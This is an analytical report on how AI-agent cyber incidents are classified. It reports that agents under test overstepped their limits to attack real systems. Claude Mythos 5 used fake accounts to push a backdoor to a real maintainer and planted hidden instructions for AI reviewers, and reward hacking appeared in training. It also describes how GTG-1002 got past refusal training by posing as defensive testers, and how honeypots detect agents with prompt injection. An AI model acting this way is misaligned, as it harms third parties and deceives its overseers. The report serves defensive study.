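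The case also makes the word "uninstructed" harder to apply. OpenAI had told the agents to use only the named flaw, so the attack was clearly outside its instructions. But of the 100 agents whose motives METR examined, 25 were acting at least partly on an assignment from another agent or a division of labour. Under the agencies' wording, the whole attack still counts as uninstructed, because a fellow test agent is neither an operator nor an adversary. Under Cisco's broader wording, those 25 would probably count as hijacked agents.

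Cisco's answer more accurately describes what happened to each agent. One OpenAI researcher told METR that agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, so obeying a stranger's message may have been close to what training had rewarded. But the answer describes the incident as a whole poorly, because it would divide the agents in a single attack into a few culprits and many victims, even though they all ran on the same two models. Treating the group as the unit makes more sense, and the agencies' wording ("one or more" agents) allows it.

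Other labels stressed the lack of a human attacker. *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, calls the July attack "the first publicly documented autonomous AI attack". That description is fair for the attack itself but leaves out the people who set impossible tasks, turned off the filters and restarted the tests after a compromise. The attack would have had no label under California's mandatory reporting rules, because state officials put it below the threshold.

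### Malicious code for a stranger's project

AISI measures models' hacking ability on simulated networks, where an agent has to find a protected piece of data. In July it ran these tests with internet access on, as was then its normal practice, and with the developers' cyber safeguards off. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that on 28 July AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system through an anonymity network.

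AISI then reviewed 122 attempts at two of its challenges. It counted 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet between 25 and 28 July, according to its technical paper, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to solve its challenge with a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker gets malicious code into software that the target relies on. It opened an account on GitHub, where programmers store and discuss code, and submitted its changes to a real open-source project. The project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, was a real person with no connection to the test. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that the attempt lasted 34 hours. When the maintainer objected, the agent used a fake account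 to vouch for its code and rewrote the record of its changes. "I don't think your warning is fair," it told the maintainer, as quoted in Constantin's *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (2026). The maintainer never accepted the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* describes two further actions. The agent planted hidden instructions in its submission for any AI coding assistant that might review it. In a separate run, a Mythos 5 agent published its own login details so that other agents on the same test could find them, and later left written instructions on how they should coordinate. Improvised cooperation between agents had thus appeared in tests of two companies' models within a month.

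To the maintainer, this would have looked like a familiar tactic in which a pushy contributor invents supporters. "Attempted supply-chain attack by persons unknown" describes the conduct well enough, but a maintainer who classified it that way would not have known that the operator was a government institute that could have stopped the agent at once.

A regulator that counted only damage would have recorded nothing. The control incident definition covers the case, but less clearly than it covers the one at Hugging Face. AISI had given the agent internet access, so it was allowed to go online, but it broke an implicit limit that a test on a simulated network does not extend to third parties. Because the definition refers to the operator's limits, AISI would have to say what they were, even though Anthropic had built the model.

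If the maintainer's assistant had obeyed the hidden instructions, it would have been hijacked by another agent that nobody had directed. The agencies' exclusion for prompt injection assumes an "adversarial source", which readers will naturally take to mean a person or group. The assistant's owner would have looked for a human attacker, but the attack would have come from a test at AISI. It would be safest to record two events, a hijacking at the maintainer's end and a control incident at AISI's.

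Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs and calls the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty". The word "dishonesty" describes character and doesn't convey the open internet connection or the disabled safeguards, though the assessment reports both. In August, AISI said that its design choices and configurations had, to some degree, made the behaviour possible.

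### What the replays found

In August, AISI could not tell whether the agent had understood that it was dealing with real people. The agent had written that GitHub was "genuinely real" but still treated the developers as part of the test. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* quotes AISI's verdict of "a mixed picture".

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tried to settle the matter for AISI by rebuilding the evaluation as a closed simulation. They ran Mythos 5 and models from several providers in the simulation and observed their behaviour. They also asked the models about the scope of the test and what an attack would do.

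Mythos 5 again often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its reasons did not support that conclusion. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) accompanies the study. In one variation, telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the rate of attacks. Other providers' models showed similar problems to a lesser degree.

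The replays were simulations, so a model that decided nobody real was involved was right, and its attack hurt no one. But the researchers focus on the quality of the model's reasoning. Mythos 5 had given the same sort of bad reasons in July, when the people were real, and a model that believes "this is only a test" on weak grounds will still believe it when it is false. The researchers therefore advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

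This seems right, though the replays can't show what the model believed when it acted. Its answer to a direct question may have little to do with what drove its behaviour during a task. The attack rate may have stayed the same because the model disregarded the fact that the target was a real person, or because it did not believe what the researchers told it. These two faults would need different training to correct. The distinction makes no practical difference to the maintainer, since either way, telling the agent the facts did not restrain it.

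Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays and said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the drop in attacks. Anthropic assessed incidents in its own tests and found Mythos 5 to be an outlier for biased reasoning and recklessness. It could not trace the biased reasoning to a single cause in training, but found that it had declined across its released models, which it suspects is due to newer training environments. If awareness of the test explains much of the improvement, the newer models could behave worse in real use than the replays suggest.

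### Failed containment or misaligned behaviour

Plenty of evidence supports reading these incidents as failed containment. OpenAI gave many of its test agents the same login for the package server. It let a test continue after an alert, and one of the flaws that agents exploited on 19 July was already public. AISI connected hacking agents to the internet. All of this fits Thallam's view that such failures come from faulty environments, and OpenAI concedes in its list of security lessons that groups of agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions". After 20 July, OpenAI at first blocked all outgoing network access from its research environment. If it had done so on 5 July, its agents would probably never have reached Hugging Face.

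The events of that week also suggest that containment failures alone do not explain the incidents. After OpenAI closed one route and restarted, agents opened another within days, so something was making them look for routes.

OpenAI found a partial explanation for the agents' behaviour in its training records. In one exercise, an agent that was supposed to recreate a hidden program gained access to the original and copied it, and the training process rewarded the result. During one of the research model's training runs, agents probed systems outside their task more and more often. Their unauthorised messages to each other became more serious, though not much more common. OpenAI calls the underlying problem reward hacking. Its report has separate chapters on the lessons for security and for alignment.

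The AISI figures also suggest that Mythos 5 was more inclined than the other models to take unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. AISI found such actions in ten of its 122 runs, and Anthropic attributes nine such runs to Mythos 5, out of 43. If those 43 are among the 122, only one of the remaining 79 runs included such actions. AISI had allowed internet access in its tests generally, so a difference that large is hard to attribute to the environment. However, the samples are small, and the runs may have differed in other ways.

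In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that customers get. A second model that reviews risky actions would also have flagged most of the dangerous ones. The July behaviour is therefore weak evidence of how often a customer's agent would do the same. These findings are less reassuring about large tests, because OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents at once and a single agent started the message board.

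Both explanations are needed. Poor containment explains why the agents could reach real companies and people, and misalignment explains why they attacked them when their own reasoning showed that the attack was out of scope, or when they should have realised this from the facts. If an investigator has to choose one cause and records "failed containment", the company will improve the containment and put the model back to work without retraining it, whereas if the investigator records "misaligned behaviour", the company will retrain the model but may leave the shared login in place.

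### California and the European Commission

The authorities that have acted so far have targeted the companies. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The claim that a company failed to take care is a familiar one in law, and it does not require the agent to have legal status.

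In court, much may depend on whether the attack was foreseeable. In April, it would have been plausible to claim that nobody could have expected agents to band together and attack an outside company. That claim is harder to make after the alerts of 27 June and 5 July, and OpenAI itself writes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Its technical report, however, describes a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". The safety vocabulary may both help and hurt OpenAI, because calling reward hacking a long-standing problem also means admitting that it knew about the problem.

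By mid-October, the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026). The Commission included Anthropic because its models had also attacked real systems during tests. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

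Since 2 August the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Hugging Face attack took place three weeks earlier. Some lawyers also argue that an exemption for research puts such testing outside the law. If they are right, whether the law applies depends on whether the agents were being tested or in use, although this made no difference to Hugging Face during the attack.

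## Attacks that people start and agents carry out

Spies and criminals use agents in attacks where a person picks the target and an agent does much of the breaking in. By contrast, nobody ordered the agents that attacked Hugging Face to do so. When a person starts the attack, the actor is plainly human and the US agencies' definition of a control incident doesn't apply. But people still disagree about whether these attacks use a new technique or an old one done faster.

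### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that a group was using Claude Code, its coding agent, to try to spy on roughly 30 organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) lists technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies among the targets. Anthropic concluded that the Chinese state sponsored the group, which it labelled GTG-1002, and confirmed that a handful of the intrusions had succeeded. It spent ten days mapping the campaign and banned the group's accounts as it found them.

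The group had built its own scaffold around Claude Code. The scaffold connected the model to a remote machine for running commands, a web browser, and tools for analysing code and testing flaws. It also split each attack into small jobs, such as scanning a server or checking whether a password worked, and gave them to separate copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate by itself. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security firms and that it was helping with defensive testing. This got past its training to refuse to help with attacks for long enough to launch the campaign.

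An attack began when a person entered a target. Claude then mapped the target's systems, looked at how people logged in to them and searched for weaknesses, often on several targets at once. In one example, it found a flaw that let outsiders make a server send requests on their behalf. It researched the flaw, wrote code to exploit it, checked that the code worked and wrote a report. After a person read the report and approved the attack, Claude broke in and started exploring the internal network. Claude's part took one to four hours, and the person's took two to ten minutes.

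Once inside, Claude collected passwords and certificates, tested which systems each one opened, and used them to move around. People reviewed what it had collected and decided whether it could enter the most sensitive systems. In a second example, Claude logged in to a database with stolen credentials, copied the password records, created a hidden account for later use, downloaded the results and sorted them by their value as intelligence. This took two to six hours, after which a person spent five to twenty minutes reviewing the findings and approving what to steal. Claude had already created the hidden account, so approval at the end of a stage left some consequential choices to it.

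Claude also kept notes on everything it found, which let the operators resume after a break. Anthropic thinks the operators passed their access to other teams once they had the intelligence they wanted.

Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work, based on the volume and pace of requests. At the peak, the AI carried out several operations per second, too fast for a person to direct each one. In both examples, the person's share of the time was at most about a seventh, which is consistent with the estimate. But the percentage measures only the amount of work, and people still made a few important decisions. They chose the targets, approved the move from reconnaissance to attack, authorised the use of stolen credentials and decided what data to take.

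Some evidence supports calling this an old attack done faster. The group relied overwhelmingly on free, standard tools, such as network scanners and password crackers, and wrote code to connect them. Claude also reported credentials that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its claims. Anthropic considered this unreliability an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, at least with the models of 2025.

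Almost everything known about the campaign comes from Anthropic, which could see the group's requests to Claude. Its report, unlike CISA's advisory on the GeoServer intrusion, doesn't include internet addresses or file names that other organisations could search for.

### Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts

In June 2026, Guru and colleagues compared GTG-1002 with other people who had misused Claude. They used 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned between March 2025 and March 2026 and that had enough detail to analyse. Anthropic summarised each account's activity, extracted the tactics and techniques from the summary, and matched them to version 18 of ATT&CK. The resulting 13,873 observations covered all 14 tactics in that version and 482 techniques and sub-techniques.

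Of these 832 people, 574 (69%) used Claude to prepare for an attack by developing tools, nearly always malware. Only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, or moving between machines inside a victim's network. The median account used 16 techniques.

Guru and colleagues gave each account an AI Risk Enablement Score from 0 to 100. The score adds up how threatening the person appears, how much the model contributed to the harm they asked for, and the actual or potential impact. Traditional risk formulas instead multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so the risk is zero if any one of them is zero.

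The choice between multiplying and adding matters for somebody who has written working malware with Claude's help but has no known victim. In a simplified version where each part runs from 0 to 1 and counts equally, this person might get 0.8 for threat, 0.7 for the model's contribution and 0 for impact. Multiplying these gives a risk of zero, while adding them gives 1.5 out of 3, or 50 out of 100. Guru and colleagues add the parts because they want to catch such people before they have victims. They acknowledge that, as a result, the score doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

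The share of accounts with a medium or higher score rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues interpret this mainly as a shift towards live operations inside networks, including by people of low and moderate skill. Observations of account discovery, in which an intruder looks for user accounts on a system, rose by 8.9%, while observations of attack tool development fell by 12%.

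These shifts in technique are small compared with the rise in risk. The median number of techniques was 16 in both halves, and the most common ones barely changed. Attackers may have become more dangerous in a way that ATT&CK doesn't record. Or the models may have improved during the year, raising the part of the score that measures their contribution even if the attackers' aims and skills stayed the same. Guru and colleagues add that Anthropic may have become better at detecting serious misuse. The published figures aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

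The sample also limits what the study can support, because it includes only Claude users whom Anthropic caught. It leaves out anyone running a freely downloadable model on their own machines. Choosing accounts with detailed records probably also favours people who gave the model a lot to do, since their records contain more detail.

### Thirty techniques and a score of 100

GTG-1002 got the maximum score of 100, but Guru and colleagues found its profile of 30 techniques across 13 tactics comparable to those of dozens of medium-risk accounts. Across the whole sample, the correlation between the number of techniques and the score was only 0.27, so the number of techniques accounts for roughly 7% of the variation in scores.

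A count of techniques would therefore not have picked out GTG-1002. Looking at which techniques it used would have given an analyst some reason for concern, though not enough to put it at the top. GTG-1002 was moving between machines, and the 54 accounts that used Claude for such lateral movement scored 56.4 on average, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. Five techniques, including web shells and the theft of stored passwords, were three to five times as common among the highest-risk accounts as in the full sample.

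More surprisingly, the label "used an AI agent" wouldn't have distinguished GTG-1002 either. It would have put GTG-1002 in the same group as someone who asked Claude Code to tidy up a phishing page. About 80% of the accounts had misused Claude Code, and their risk profiles were statistically indistinguishable from those of people who used the chat interface or connected their own software to the model. If GTG-1002 stood out because of how its agent linked the stages of an attack, as Guru and colleagues argue, a useful label has to describe how much of the attack an agent ran.

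Guru and colleagues tested whether the ranking depended heavily on technical skill, one component of the score. When they removed it, the top six accounts stayed in the same order and the overall ranking hardly changed. They report no such check for the model's contribution, which matters more here because GTG-1002 handed so much of the work to the model. The comparison also rests on a single campaign, although a serious one that broke into government and critical-infrastructure targets in several countries.

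### Attack scaffolds that anyone can get

GTG-1002 had to build its own scaffold. By late 2026, attackers could use ready-made ones, which CISA calls agentic offensive frameworks. Its *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) names Artex, Cairn, PentAGI, HexStrike and Cyber Strike AI. Artex, at least, is a penetration-testing tool, which security staff can use to break into systems with the owner's permission and find weaknesses before attackers do.

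Artex spread quickly among attackers. On 30 October, Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) described "a new paradigm of machine-speed intrusions" by people using it and similar tools. Three days later, *Agentic pen-testing tool employed in multiple espionage campaigns around the globe* (Jones, 2026) reported that spies had used Artex. CISA's alert links to a Microsoft post from 6 November about criminals using Artex against the financial sector. Finding Artex on a network therefore does little to identify the attacker, as was also true of the free tools the GeoServer intruders used.

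Letting an agent run an attack may matter a great deal even when its scaffold is simple. Geller (2026), in *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions*, describes research by the security company CrowdStrike on four threat actors that used agents to make decisions and run commands. Two had sophisticated scaffolds, but the two with simpler ones still broke into "numerous organizations". CrowdStrike concluded that complex engineering is not the main barrier to running such campaigns at scale. This complicates the June study, in which Guru and colleagues expected scaffold quality to become what separates the most dangerous attackers from the rest.

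Governments have started to confirm cases. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports the country's first five confirmed attacks using AI agents. Four succeeded, including two against critical infrastructure. Victims are more likely to investigate an attack that worked, so these cases can't show how often such attacks succeed. In the United States, CISA had responded to "numerous incidents" by November at federal civilian agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure, but it wouldn't say how many federal agencies were affected (Greig, *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*, 2026).

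### CISA's case that the techniques are unchanged

CISA had just dealt with many of these attacks when it published its alert on 30 November, but it did not call them a new kind of attack. It writes that the frameworks "do not change the tactics, techniques, and procedures" that attackers use or the vulnerabilities they target. The frameworks let attackers work faster and on a larger scale, reaching more organisations and trying a greater variety of routes into each.

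Other governments broadly agree. *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026) reports that Swiss, Italian and German alerts also describe familiar attacks that move faster and reach further. Britain's alert is titled "Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster".

Zurier (2026), in *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*, quotes Darren Guccione, the head of Keeper Security, who points out that attackers still go after exposed services, unpatched systems and accounts with too much access. Guccione sells products that control such access, so he has a commercial reason to stress the basics. But his point is a good one, because a server with a known flaw needs the same patch whether a person or an agent exploits it. He also warns against treating AI products as the only answer to AI attacks, and a dramatic new threat category could encourage that.

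Guru and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for CISA's position, although they want ATT&CK to change. None of the 13,873 observations was hard to place in ATT&CK, and some should have been if agents were inventing new ways to break in. The mapping is biased, because an analyst who has to choose from a list will usually find something that fits. Still, the espionage campaign with the highest score consisted of ordinary steps.

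### Whether both claims can be true

The two accounts are mostly compatible, because CISA describes the individual steps of an attack and Guru and colleagues describe how the attacker gets from one step to the next.

The GeoServer intruders, who as far as anyone knows worked by hand, broke into a second GeoServer almost two weeks after the first. If an agent had taken the same steps in the same order in four hours, the pace of the GTG-1002 example, an analyst would record the same identifiers. CISA would be right that the techniques had not changed, but so would Guru and colleagues that the list left out something important. It would not show the attack's speed, which matters because the agency's security team needed more than two weeks to notice an alert.

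CISA's claim is too broad in one respect, because TTPs include procedures, the exact way somebody carries out a technique. Having an agent read each error message and choose the next command is a different procedure from typing commands by hand or running a fixed script. CISA's observation that attackers now pursue a greater variety of routes also seems to be about procedures. It would be safer to say that agents have left tactics and techniques largely unchanged.

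In the alert, CISA also treats these attacks as a separate class for some purposes. It tells organisations to write and rehearse response plans for "AOF-enabled incidents" (AOF is CISA's abbreviation for the frameworks). This is reasonable, since a plan that works against a slow intruder may fail against a fast one. But somebody has to decide which incidents belong to the class, so an agency can need a label for them even if it denies that there is a new technique.

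ATT&CK already has labels for some kinds of automation, such as T1020, "Automated Exfiltration", which covers sending stolen data out without a person handling each transfer. A label for automated decisions between stages would extend that practice.

A better objection is that a victim sees logins, commands and network traffic, and usually has to infer whether a human or an agent chose them. Anthropic knew that an agent was choosing GTG-1002's steps because it could read the agent's side of the work. A label that only AI companies can apply with confidence would be missing from most incident records, and people might mistake its absence for evidence that a human chose the steps. Analysts should therefore be able to mark the label as unknown, but it still belongs in ATT&CK, which already covers activity that victims can't see, including writing malware.

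### What MITRE has added

MITRE has responded to AI mostly by adding particular uses of it to ATT&CK. Version 19, from April 2026, introduced "Query Public AI Services" (T1682) under reconnaissance and "Generate Content" (T1683) under preparing resources for an attack. SCYTHE, a security company, notes in its review of the release that ATT&CK adds techniques seen in real operations, not speculative ones.

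MITRE's entry for GTG-1002, *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign (C0062)*, breaks the campaign down into familiar techniques. Under T1087, account discovery, it records that "the adversary used Claude Code" to search a database for accounts with high privileges. Under T1005, collecting data from a local system, it says the adversary "tasked Claude Code" with gathering credentials and other sensitive data. Both descriptions treat the agent as the adversary's tool. This seems right for GTG-1002, because people chose the targets and approved the main steps. But "AI-orchestrated" is only part of the campaign's name, so an analyst can't attach it to another intrusion as a technique or search for every case that shares it.

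Version 20 followed in October. Rees's *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, a study aid for security exams, lists nine new techniques and sub-techniques in it. Direct and indirect prompt injection (T1699 and T1698) are the only new techniques under Execution, the tactic that covers running an attacker's commands or code. Another addition is "Anti-Automation Evasion" (T1696), which, judging by its name, concerns getting past checks meant to stop bots. None of these describes an agent that links the stages of an attack, though the prompt injection entries will help analysts record how an attacker hijacked somebody else's agent.

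The evidence required by SCYTHE's rule now exists. In June, Guru and colleagues' case for a label depended heavily on one campaign that one company had observed. Since then, CrowdStrike has documented several incidents in which agents made decisions and ran commands, and CISA has responded to many more.

During 2026, MITRE has also added material on agents to ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. But Sophos' *A double-edged bleeding edge* explains that attacks that *use* AI are still peripheral to the catalogue. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense has been reorganising ATLAS into a knowledge graph (a database of linked facts) that a planned AI agent will use. This should make the catalogue easier to search without changing what it covers.

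Companies are working out their own terms. Anthropic is developing signals to detect "multistep autonomous execution" and "AI-directed pivot decisions", which it says don't map cleanly to ATT&CK. If other AI companies use different names for the same behavior, nobody will be able to add up cases across companies.

### Sophos's scale of AI use

Sophos, a British security company, has proposed a three-level scale for the malicious use of AI that an analyst could apply as soon as an incident comes in.

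- **AI-generated:** a model produces something, such as a script, a fake website or a phishing message, and a person uses it.
- **AI-augmented:** a model supports an attack while it is under way, for instance by improving reconnaissance or cloning a voice during a phone call.
- **AI-orchestrated:** a person sets the goal and an agent carries out the steps. Sophos puts GTG-1002 here and calls it the fullest documented example.

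The scale improves on a single label for "AI attacks" because its levels create different problems. Existing filters may still catch phishing messages written by a model, although there will be more of them. An agent inside a network shortens the time between finding a weakness and using it. Sophos also accepts that an agent may run only part of an attack, for example when a person breaks in and then hands over to the agent.

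The middle level is too mixed to mark a boundary. It includes real-time face-swapping for fraud, in which a person does the deceiving, and LameHug, malware that Ukrainian officials linked with moderate confidence to the Russian group APT28. While running on a victim's machine, LameHug prompted a model for commands to collect information and steal data. The model wrote different commands for different machines, so nobody had typed or approved them individually. LameHug is closer to an agent than to a face-swap, but it isn't obviously an agent, because a model can write commands without studying the results and deciding what to do next.

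Sophos's scale also has no level for an agent that attacks without orders. Its other main branch covers attacks on AI, such as a poisoned software package that a coding agent installs. The Hugging Face attack fits neither branch, since nobody was using the agents maliciously or had attacked them. The scale is no less useful for attacks that people start, but a security team with only this scale would have to guess that a malicious user was behind such an attack, as Hugging Face did.

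### Where assistance ends and agent execution begins

The clearest way to distinguish agent execution from assistance is by whether the model or a person chooses the next step. Agent execution begins when a scaffold runs a model's commands against a target and returns the results to the model, and the model, rather than a person, chooses the next command. If a person reads the model's suggestion and decides whether to run it, the model is assisting, however good the suggestion is.

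This test allows human approval at certain points. GTG-1002's operators approved the move to exploitation, but they spent only a few minutes reviewing several hours of work, so they did not choose each step. An operator who had read and approved every command would have been using an assistant. If an operator had clicked "approve" several times a second, the timing would show that they had not read the commands.

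It makes sense to apply the test to each stage of an attack separately. A percentage for the whole campaign, like Anthropic's 80–90%, is hard to compare between cases, because a thousand trivial scans can count for more than one decision to steal a database. Applied this way, the test gives the following results.

| Case | What the model did | What people did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusions in Mexico and Ecuador described by Unit 42 | Enhanced the attackers' capabilities, probably through a chat program on their servers | Ran scripts to alter and steal data | Assistance, on the published evidence |
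| LameHug | Wrote commands for each infected machine | Released the malware | Borderline; execution only if the model saw results and chose again |
| Breach of Mexican government bodies | Wrote tools, carried out much of the technical work and singled out an industrial system | Directed the campaign and deployed some of the tools | Assistance in some stages, execution in others |
| GTG-1002 | Scanned, broke in, moved around and sorted stolen data | Chose targets and approved the main stages | Execution in most stages |

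The first row relies on Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, which found that the attackers had set up their own copies of NextChat, a program for chatting with models, on the machines they used for the operation. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that a person was reading the answers.

The Mexican government breach shows why a single label for a campaign can mislead. Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* describes an unidentified attacker who used commercial AI to break into 11 government organisations and a city's water utility between December 2025 and February 2026. Dragos, which specialises in industrial security, found that the AI had identified a neighbouring network of industrial control equipment although nobody had asked it about such equipment.

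According to VPN Central's *Hackers used Claude AI to identify OT systems*, Dragos examined more than 350 files, mostly scripts and logs, and concluded that Claude was the main technical executor. OpenAI's models processed the stolen data and wrote reports in Spanish. Claude identified the interface to the industrial equipment as a valuable target and helped work out a route to it. The attackers didn't get in, and the AI introduced no new industrial attack techniques.

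Sophos rates this attacker's AI-written scripts at the lowest level of its scale and other parts of the campaign at the highest. MITRE calls the breach "AI-assisted" in its October release notes and GTG-1002's campaign "AI-orchestrated", so it already has separate terms for something like this distinction. The term "AI-assisted" obscures the most interesting part of the water utility case, which is that an attacker with no evident interest in industrial equipment got a plan for reaching it because the model had identified the opportunity.

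Nobody told Claude to look for that equipment, but this was not a control incident, because the operator was the attacker, who had directed it to break into the utility and, as far as is known, had not put the industrial network off limits. The attacker remains responsible for the whole intrusion. But if the incident were recorded only as "AI-assisted", investigators would look for a person with an interest in water systems, when the idea of targeting them may have come from the model.

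CISA defines ready-made frameworks as tools that automate *stages* of an attack, and a person can use one to scan for weaknesses and then do everything else by hand. An analyst who finds Artex in an intrusion knows that an agent could have run the attack, but still has to establish which stages it ran.

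## Telling an agent from a person or a script

An analyst who finds Artex on a server is lucky. Most victims have to infer from their own records whether a person, a fixed script or an agent chose the steps. The inference is hard because an agent can be as fast as a script and as flexible as a person. Speed may show that nobody was typing, and a sensible reaction to an unexpected error may rule out a script. To make a good case for an agent, an investigator needs evidence of both from the same stretch of activity.

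### Timing, adaptation and breadth

Timing is the easiest signal to measure. In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) timed their own test agents before trying to catch hostile ones on the internet. The agents, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, typically replied to a server within 1.7 seconds, while people needed several seconds to read, think and type. But most of the ordinary bots that attacked the server also replied in under 1.7 seconds, so a fast reply rules out a person but doesn't distinguish an agent from a script.

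A slow reply is ambiguous too, because an agent may be running on an overloaded machine or waiting for its operator's approval. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in a report on detecting hostile agents, suggest that the pattern of delays can help. If an intruder moves quickly through routine steps but pauses at major decisions, a person may be reviewing an agent's work. The GTG-1002 attacks would probably have shown this pattern, since the AI worked for hours between short human reviews.

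Adaptation is harder to recognise. *AI agent at the wheel* (Clark, 2026) describes an intrusion that the cloud security company Sysdig recorded on 10 May 2026. The attacker got in through a known flaw in marimo, a programming notebook that runs in a browser, then copied two cloud credentials and used them to fetch a login key from Amazon's service for storing secrets. With that key, the attacker opened eight sessions on a second machine and copied an internal database, all within 113 seconds.

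Clark, who heads Sysdig's threat research, accepts that speed and parallel sessions prove only automation. The distinction between a script and an agent depends on whether somebody wrote the commands in advance or a model composed them during the attack. Part of the evidence for a model is that the attacker kept using the output of earlier commands. One command printed a file containing a database password, and later ones used the password. Clark concedes that a script could also do this if its author had written code to find the password in the output.

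The form of the commands also suggests an agent. They printed a row of dashes between results, threw away error messages and cut long listings off at 30 or 40 lines. The dashes help a program separate results that arrive as one block, and the cut-offs keep the text short enough for a model to read. Any one of these habits could appear in a careful programmer's script, but Clark argues that a script for a known target would not have needed them all. One block of commands also began with a comment in Chinese meaning "See what else we can do", which would be odd in a finished script.

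Two of Clark's other arguments are weaker. Clark rules out a human typist because the sessions came from six internet addresses at a "sub-second cadence", but the same passage puts the pace at one block of commands every ten seconds. The attacker was also using a service that spreads requests over many addresses, which would have spread a person's requests too. Clark also points out that the attacker copied a table called "credential" although nothing on the machine showed what the database was for, and infers that a model guessed the name. But the attacker had asked the database for a list of its tables eight seconds earlier, and may have found the name in that list.

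An agent still seems the most likely explanation. The main alternative is a person quickly pasting a chatbot's commands into a terminal, which would leave much the same traces but would count as assistance. Clark's *Agentic threat actor hits the orchestration plane* reports a second intrusion through the same flaw on 29 May, in which an agent broke out of a container, an isolated environment for running software.

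Breadth of activity can mislead, as speed can. Worms and botnets (networks of hijacked computers) have long attacked thousands of machines at once, but they use the same methods on each, as Mittelsteadt and colleagues note. Many simultaneous intrusions that differ in their details are therefore better evidence of agents than many identical ones. However, a big team of people could produce the same pattern, and a single victim usually can't see it because the other intrusions are on other networks.

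Hugging Face was an exception because so much of the activity took place on its own systems. It had a log of more than 17,000 events from a swarm of short-lived environments, and could even see that the agent system appeared to be built on a scaffold for security research.

### Palisade Research's decoy servers

A defender can also set up a honeypot, a decoy system with no legitimate users, so anyone who connects to it is suspect. In 2024, Reworr and Volkov of Palisade Research built one of the first honeypots for detecting AI agents. They adapted Cowrie, a widely used decoy that imitates a server accepting remote logins, and ran it at ten internet addresses in various countries. To attract attackers, they gave it domain names that looked sensitive and had it listed on search engines that hackers use.

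The trap was a prompt injection planted by the defender. A visitor who logged in saw a normal welcome text followed by an "important message" to any language model, telling it to run a made-up command before continuing its task. A script would ignore the message because it doesn't read prose, and a person would have little reason to obey it. Reworr and Volkov counted any visitor that obeyed as a potential agent, and as a confirmed one if it also replied at machine speed. The decoy sent visitors that obeyed a second request, for the instructions their operators had given them.

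In about three months, the decoys recorded 8,130,731 attempts and eight potential agents. One of the eight obeyed the message and had a median reply time of 1.7 seconds, but it did not reveal its instructions. Another obeyed but often took more than ten seconds between commands, and Reworr and Volkov thought it was probably a person who happened to follow the message.

By December 2025, the project's public dashboard, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, listed 16.6 million attempts, 14 potential agents and three confirmed ones. The 14 detections came from only seven addresses, so there may have been fewer than 14 attackers. Mittelsteadt and colleagues report a total of more than 21 million attempts by early 2026, with the counts of potential and confirmed agents unchanged.

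Mittelsteadt and colleagues think the low numbers suggest that autonomous hacking agents were not yet a significant force, but they warn that the decoys recorded only a narrow slice of attacks, mostly opportunistic scanning. The counts would also be low if agents were common but no longer fell for the trap. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) write that developers increasingly train models to resist planted instructions. They also cite a test in which an attacking agent recognised open-source honeypots 97% of the time when its prompt listed the clues to look for, and 19% of the time without the list.

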